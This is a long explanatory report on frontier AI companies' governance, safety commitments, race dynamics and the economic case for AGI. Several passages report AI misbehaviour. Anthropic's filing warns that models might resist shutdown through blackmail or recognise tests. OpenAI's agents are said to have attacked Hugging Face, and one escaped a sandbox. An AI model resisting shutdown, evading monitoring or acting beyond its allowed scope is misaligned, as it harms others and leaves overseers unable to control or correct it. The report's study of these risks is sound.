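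That rule is much stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, courts normally give directors wide discretion over how to balance the public purpose against profit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so someone who lost a job to AGI could not. The shareholders who sue generally need to own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million worth of shares if it is listed.

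The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's stricter rules. They secured 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged them to block it. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) wanted, among other things, to stop the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the Foundation's board must report to both offices twice a year, and senior company staff must do so every quarter. Both offices reserve the right to go to court.

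The weak point in the OpenAI Foundation's supervision of the company is that their boards overlap. In October 2025 almost the same people sat on both, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not also serve on the company's board. Two directors on a board of eight could raise concerns but couldn't outvote the rest.

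Accounts also differ on who can dismiss the company's directors. Transformer reports that only the Foundation can, but Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation's right to do so as non-exclusive. If shareholders can dismiss directors too, they might remove one who blocked a profitable release, even if the Foundation supported that director.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The non-profit's board did try to exert control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors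 who had voted against him were leaving.

OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after poor results in safety tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports. The Safety and Security Committee exists to make this kind of decision. But the newspaper attributes the decision to OpenAI in general, so it is not evidence that the committee would overrule Altman.

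### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money, sued the company in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, both men removed and the 2025 restructuring reversed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

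Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promise ended without a ruling on whether that promise is legally binding. In May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

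Musk said he had only understood the full extent of the change in 2023. He told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it. OpenAI replied that he had known much earlier. Its lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

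Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was still open after the verdict. Winning the appeal would probably only give him another chance to argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. Others would probably struggle to bring a similar case, because few people gave OpenAI enough money to have a claim and the two attorneys general have already accepted the restructuring.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

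When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. This was an unusually strong commitment, because OpenAI's biggest investor would have lost access to the technology just as it became most valuable. The companies then had to agree on how to tell when AGI had arrived, and they revised that agreement more than once.

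| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Its rights to the technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | OpenAI | Its rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agreed | Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but not its access to models before 2032 |
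| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing |

The 2019 definition became public when the 36-page contract was an exhibit in Musk's case, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that The Information reported the $100 billion profit test in December 2024. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since Apple makes about that much in a year, largely by selling phones. But the figure had a rationale under the old ceiling on profits, because once OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were owed, the rest of the value was meant for the non-profit.

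OpenAI had a strong incentive to declare AGI early, because doing so would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly worried about this (Fortune, 2025). The expert panel that Microsoft (2025) announced was a sensible remedy, although the announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would decide.

The companies then dropped the clause. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), and Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* puts the cap on total payments at $38 billion. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return for certainty, and a person familiar with its position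 told The Irish Times that it no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel never had to rule. Five months after the clause ended, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A formal declaration could have led to a dispute over billions of dollars under the October 2025 terms, but by September 2026 it would have had no effect on the contract.

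### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their own successors. The trust holds Class T shares, which have no claim on profits but elect directors who together form a majority of the board, according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the American public.)

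Anthropic's founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many new shares the company sells. Public investors get voting Class A shares, while Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

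This structure protects Anthropic well from investors who want more profit and less caution, but much less well if the founders themselves become less cautious. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and the people who would have to change their minds also hold most of the votes. The trust would face its real test if it tried to stop a release the founders wanted.

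### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic publicly filed the S-1 for its IPO in late October 2026, and Zvi wrote in his newsletter that the share sale was due in November. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. If its models help build their successors, a flaw could pass from one to the next, and new models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them properly.

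According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic admitted in an earlier draft that a model may recognise a test, which limits what the test can reveal about the model's safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that its rivals will adopt similar ones.

These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risks. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the SEC or shareholders could act if Anthropic hid a serious danger. But a frank warning protects the company, because an investor who loses money after a model misbehaves can't easily claim to have been misled. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

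The warning is highly unusual for a share offering but milder than those in Amodei's essays. Zvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic is much more specific about what it owes its suppliers than about what it spends on safety. It has agreed to buy $111 billion of cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Nobody can sue Anthropic if that share falls below 6%, as a supplier could over an unpaid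 bill. Having to pay its suppliers also gives Anthropic a reason to keep selling more capable models.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company with no duty to humanity in its charter. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status after Google bought the laboratory in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a majority of its votes. Google can also change its principles, as it did in February 2025 when it removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

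Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he controls about 60% of the votes while owning a much smaller share of the company. If he gave up the aim of superintelligence for everyone and kept the best models for Meta's own use, the other shareholders could not outvote him, and they might not want to, since the change could make them richer.

xAI used to have a stronger legal tie to its purpose. Musk set it up in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. That was only months after he had sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, now owns xAI, according to Hindustan Times.

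### Voluntary safety frameworks

Most of the leading American companies have published safety frameworks. These list dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, describe how the company will test for them, and set thresholds for adding safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and can rewrite the frameworks.

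In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise from its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and others reported. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead, and it updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

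The reason has some merit, because a pause by one company might do little to reduce the danger. But the old promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Every other company can use the same excuse, and it is easiest to use in a close race, where a rushed release is most likely.

A California law, SB 53, has made the frameworks partly enforceable since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a tiny sum for companies worth around $1 trillion. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so the law can hold Anthropic to its current policy but not to the one it published in 2023.

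### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and existential safety. They relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the very capable systems it says it is building.

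The institute did not award the grades itself, but it campaigns for limits on AI, which may have influenced its choice of indicators. A grade of D shows that companies expecting AGI within a few years had not convinced a panel of specialists that they were ready for it. It doesn't show that a company will lose control of its AI, because nobody knows exactly what an adequate plan would contain. Anthropic received its grades before it dropped its promise to pause.

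## Why do companies build what their own leaders call dangerous?

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all warned that AI could cause human extinction, but their companies have kept building it. The leaders' main defence is that others would build it anyway, probably with less care. Every company can say this about its rivals, so they may all go faster than any of them thinks is safe. In 2026 some of them began looking for a way to slow down together.

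### How likely do the leaders think a disaster is?

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included executives from Microsoft and Google but not Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

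Some leaders have been more specific in interviews, but they were not all talking about the same outcome.

| Leader | Date | Outcome | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" | No figure; he called it the bad case |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse or conflict | 10–25% |
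| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | An AI catastrophe, which he did not define | No figure; "non-zero" |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These figures are guesses. Musk was talking about extinction, while Amodei's figures also cover disasters that most people might survive, so Musk may be more worried than Amodei.

In January 2026 Amodei called disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In his November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He can believe in a 25% risk and still run an AI company because he thinks Anthropic can reduce that risk.

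In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

### Four arguments for building it anyway

The most common argument is that other companies will build powerful AI whatever one company does, so a company that stops loses its influence without making anyone safer. But the least careful company can say the same, and each new competitor makes it more true. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking the risks seriously enough. They then founded a competitor. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* complains that Amodei says others will go ahead regardless and so rules out doing very much. Amodei could reply that he now campaigns for laws that would bind everyone. The prospect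 of others continuing is a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify opposing an agreement that would stop them all.

Anthropic also argues that having a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer. It can study the most capable models, and its rivals may copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Staying ahead is expensive, which exposes a careful company to the same commercial pressure as its rivals. Quartz notes that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

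He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is not a neutral judge, but there is some independent evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting in evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with halting a training run, so this example doesn't show that rivals would copy a larger one.

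A third argument is that more people would die if AI were delayed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if powerful AI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a delay that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

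Extra time helps only if people use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues in his September essay that today's models reveal much more, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

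The last argument is that an authoritarian state, probably China, might build powerful AI first and use it to repress its own people or dominate others. One objection is that an AI system nobody can control is no safer in American hands. Racing may also help Chinese companies, since it gives them more American models to copy or steal. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures worked, democratic countries could slow down and still stay ahead, so the argument supports keeping a lead rather than going as fast as possible.

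### The race as a game

Companies that all fear a disaster can still race towards it, because the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Suppose that two equally capable companies, A and B, are competing for a market worth 100. They share it if they go at the same speed, but if only one races, it takes everything. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

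| What the companies do | A's average payoff if a catastrophe counts as 0 | A's average payoff if a catastrophe counts as −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| Only A races | 80 | 40 |
| Only B races | 0 | −40 |
| Both race | 35 | −25 |

In the middle column, A treats a catastrophe as no worse than earning nothing. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B slows down, and 35 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 35 each, though each would get 50 if both slowed down.

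In the last column, A treats a catastrophe as a real loss, perhaps because its leaders would die too. A then does better by slowing down if B does, but it still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same.

Verification could be enough to solve the stag hunt. If outside evaluators confirmed that B had slowed down, A would have no reason to race. OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, the same problem A has in the last column.

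Verification would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it knew that B had slowed down. The companies would also need a penalty for racing, which would have to be more than 35 with these numbers. They would still need verification to detect breaches and apply the penalty.

The real race has more than two companies, and they make these choices repeatedly. Repetition can encourage cooperation, because a company that cheats now can expect less of it later. But that threat is a weak deterrent if the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips used to train AI).

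Any agreement would also be difficult to negotiate. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and would need government support. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks companies and countries might find it harder to reach an agreement than the superpowers did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

### From the employees' letter to the September pause

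In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter about the risks of AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*).

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

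On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best".

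Hubinger's figure is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it covers only the worst outcome in the next ten years, so he could easily be the more pessimistic of the two. Coxon and Hubinger both considered the danger serious, but only Hubinger stayed at Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two new reasons to slow down. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

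He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
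3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he didn't back any specific policy.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but not that companies will do so when a rival is about to overtake them.

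Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". On September 28 it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

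President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Axios reported that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed, and he said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His opposition is a bigger obstacle than Zuckerberg's because Amodei's second and third steps need government support. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

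### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's essay of November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They thought people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They said the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

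OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on November 22. Perplexity is based on the same predictions that a model makes in pretraining, but on text it has not seen before. If p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

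A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 100% would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that when OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, it began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years.

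Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, when models will give the correct token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A company can't set a limit on a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, but it can stop at a chosen score and check for new ones, which is the best argument for his measure.

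The measure's biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *What is perplexity metric* that models can become much more capable by learning to reason at length, which doesn't improve their perplexity. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to exceed GPT-4's score, they could still have made nearly all the progress of those three years.

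Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's come from text in its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and companies divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which would avoid the token problem, but companies would still need shared test data.

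Perplexity also can't show how smart a model is "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do, so by this measure AI overtook people years ago.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki's one example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. But he didn't explain how to measure success or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, companies would have a common measure of progress but couldn't be sure that their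 rivals had slowed down.

### Anthropic's delay

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that this was not a response to a specific incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company won't use a new frontier model to help improve future models for the first 14 days after training it.

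He also proposed laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement. Governments could block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The delay had a downside for Anthropic, since it had sold $81 billion of shares on November 19 and its new investors presumably want it to keep up with OpenAI. But the company had told them in its S-1 that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi notes.

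The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. If Claude took six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", but even with the six-week delay it would provide much less than the extra year or two he wanted in September.

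## What is the case that AGI would be radically beneficial?

Many people who consider AGI dangerous still want someone to build it, because they expect it to cure diseases and reduce poverty much sooner than people could alone. They argue that a shortage of skilled thought holds back research. Good scientists are rare, take decades to train and can work on only a few problems at a time. A company could run as many copies of an AGI as its computers allowed, which would make skilled thought cheap and plentiful. Science would then advance much faster, and incomes would grow faster too, because new technology is the main reason people today are richer than their great-grandparents.

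The argument depends on how much of the delay in science and business comes from a shortage of intelligence, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for a five-year trial to end.

### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way a "country of geniuses" will sometimes be short of something other than genius. He lists five limits:

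- Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done one after another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, often for good reasons.
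- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for example by developing tests on cells that replace slower tests on live animals.

He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments would still have to wait for the results of others.

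Amodei's evidence for the tenfold figure is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is reasonable evidence that cleverer researchers would help, but it doesn't establish how much. Scientists who make one famous discovery get more money and better students, which makes a second one easier. And a missed opportunity is easier to see afterwards, when people have forgotten the many equally promising ideas that failed.

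Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Drugs that worked well would need smaller trials, and regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. But COVID was spreading so fast that researchers could soon see whether the vaccines prevented it. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to follow healthy people for many years, however good the drug was.

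He predicts that this decade of progress could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, and cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. The cancer figure goes beyond his own premise. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take about 150 years.

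Amodei's prediction that the human lifespan could double to 150 is weaker still. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but mostly because fewer children died, whereas reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference and relies on the general trend. He also admits that even if scientists doubled the lifespan within ten years, they might not know it yet.

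### How automation could speed up growth

Economists often describe an economy's output with an equation like this one:

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 32%, because there aren't enough people to use the new machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so the supply of labour limits growth.

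AGI could remove that limit, because a company could add labour by buying more computers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the number of digital workers could grow quickly enough to produce explosive growth, even if technology improved no faster than before. Explosive growth here means about 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate in rich countries. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

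Growth would speed up further if AI produced ideas as well as goods. Suppose the economy doubles its capital and digital labour, and the extra digital researchers raise productivity, A, by 10%. Output then rises by 120% rather than 100%, which funds an even larger expansion next time. This resembles recursive self-improvement, but the feedback loop involves the whole economy.

The argument depends on digital workers being cheap. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates their running costs from the price of computing and the amount of computation a human brain seems to do. According to the paper, the case is more persuasive if AGI takes another 10 to 20 years, since computers could by then be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. If AGI arrives in 2028, as Hassabis thinks it may, it might be too expensive at first to replace most workers.

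Tasks that machines can't do are a more lasting obstacle. Suppose a product needs 100 hours of human work, and AI can do 50 of those hours for free. The same workforce can then make twice as much, but no more, however well the AI does its share. If AI does 90 hours, output can rise tenfold, and if it does 99, a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

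Economists call these tasks weak links or bottlenecks. They matter less if businesses can easily replace what AI doesn't make cheap with what it does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, businesses can't easily substitute one task for another, so the slowly improving human tasks hold growth back.

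*GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI automation might affect the economy, includes bottlenecks of this kind. But it uses a single fixed number for how well AI can substitute for human labour, and it leaves out laws that might reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases. Small changes in assumptions like these can change a forecast from explosive growth to a modest boom, so growth models are better at showing what explosive growth would require than at predicting whether it will happen.

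### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize later that year, calculated this by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

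He took from an earlier study that 19.9% of tasks were exposed to AI, and from another that businesses would find it worth automating about 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. He based the saving on two experiments, which *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) identifies as a study of call-centre staff and an online test of office tasks. The first found a gain of about 14% and the second about 40%, for an average of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%.

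He thought even this might be too high, because both experiments used tasks that are fairly easy for AI. According to MIT Sloan, the effect on GDP would be closer to 1%, compared with the 7% that Goldman Sachs had predicted for the world economy.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a sequel with the same main title, repeats the calculation with newer evidence. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Each year of progress in AI models also cut the time needed by 8%. If that trend continued for five years, people with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as people without it.

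| Version | Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Gain per task | Labour's share of costs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| 2025 update | 19.9% | All | 175% | 57% | 20% |
| Update, using time saved | 19.9% | All | 64% | 57% | 7% |
| Update, using time saved and Acemoglu's 23% | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

The updated total of 20% is too high because it uses the rise in productivity, while Acemoglu's method requires the cost saving. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive does the same job in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labor cost. With that saving, the total is about 7%, though it would be somewhat higher if people bought more of whatever became cheaper. The update also assumes that businesses will use AI for every exposed task. If they use it for only 23% of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the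 total is 1.7%.

The 23% therefore matters more than how good AI is at each task, and it is now the most doubtful number in his calculation. It came from a study of computer vision that estimated when building a visual inspection system would be profitable, but a business can now rent a general-purpose model for many tasks instead of building one. The 19.9% is also out of date because the study behind it predates agents that can work alone for hours. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with a wider range of affected occupations and projected a gain of about 1.5% by 2035, which is twice his estimate but far short of explosive growth.

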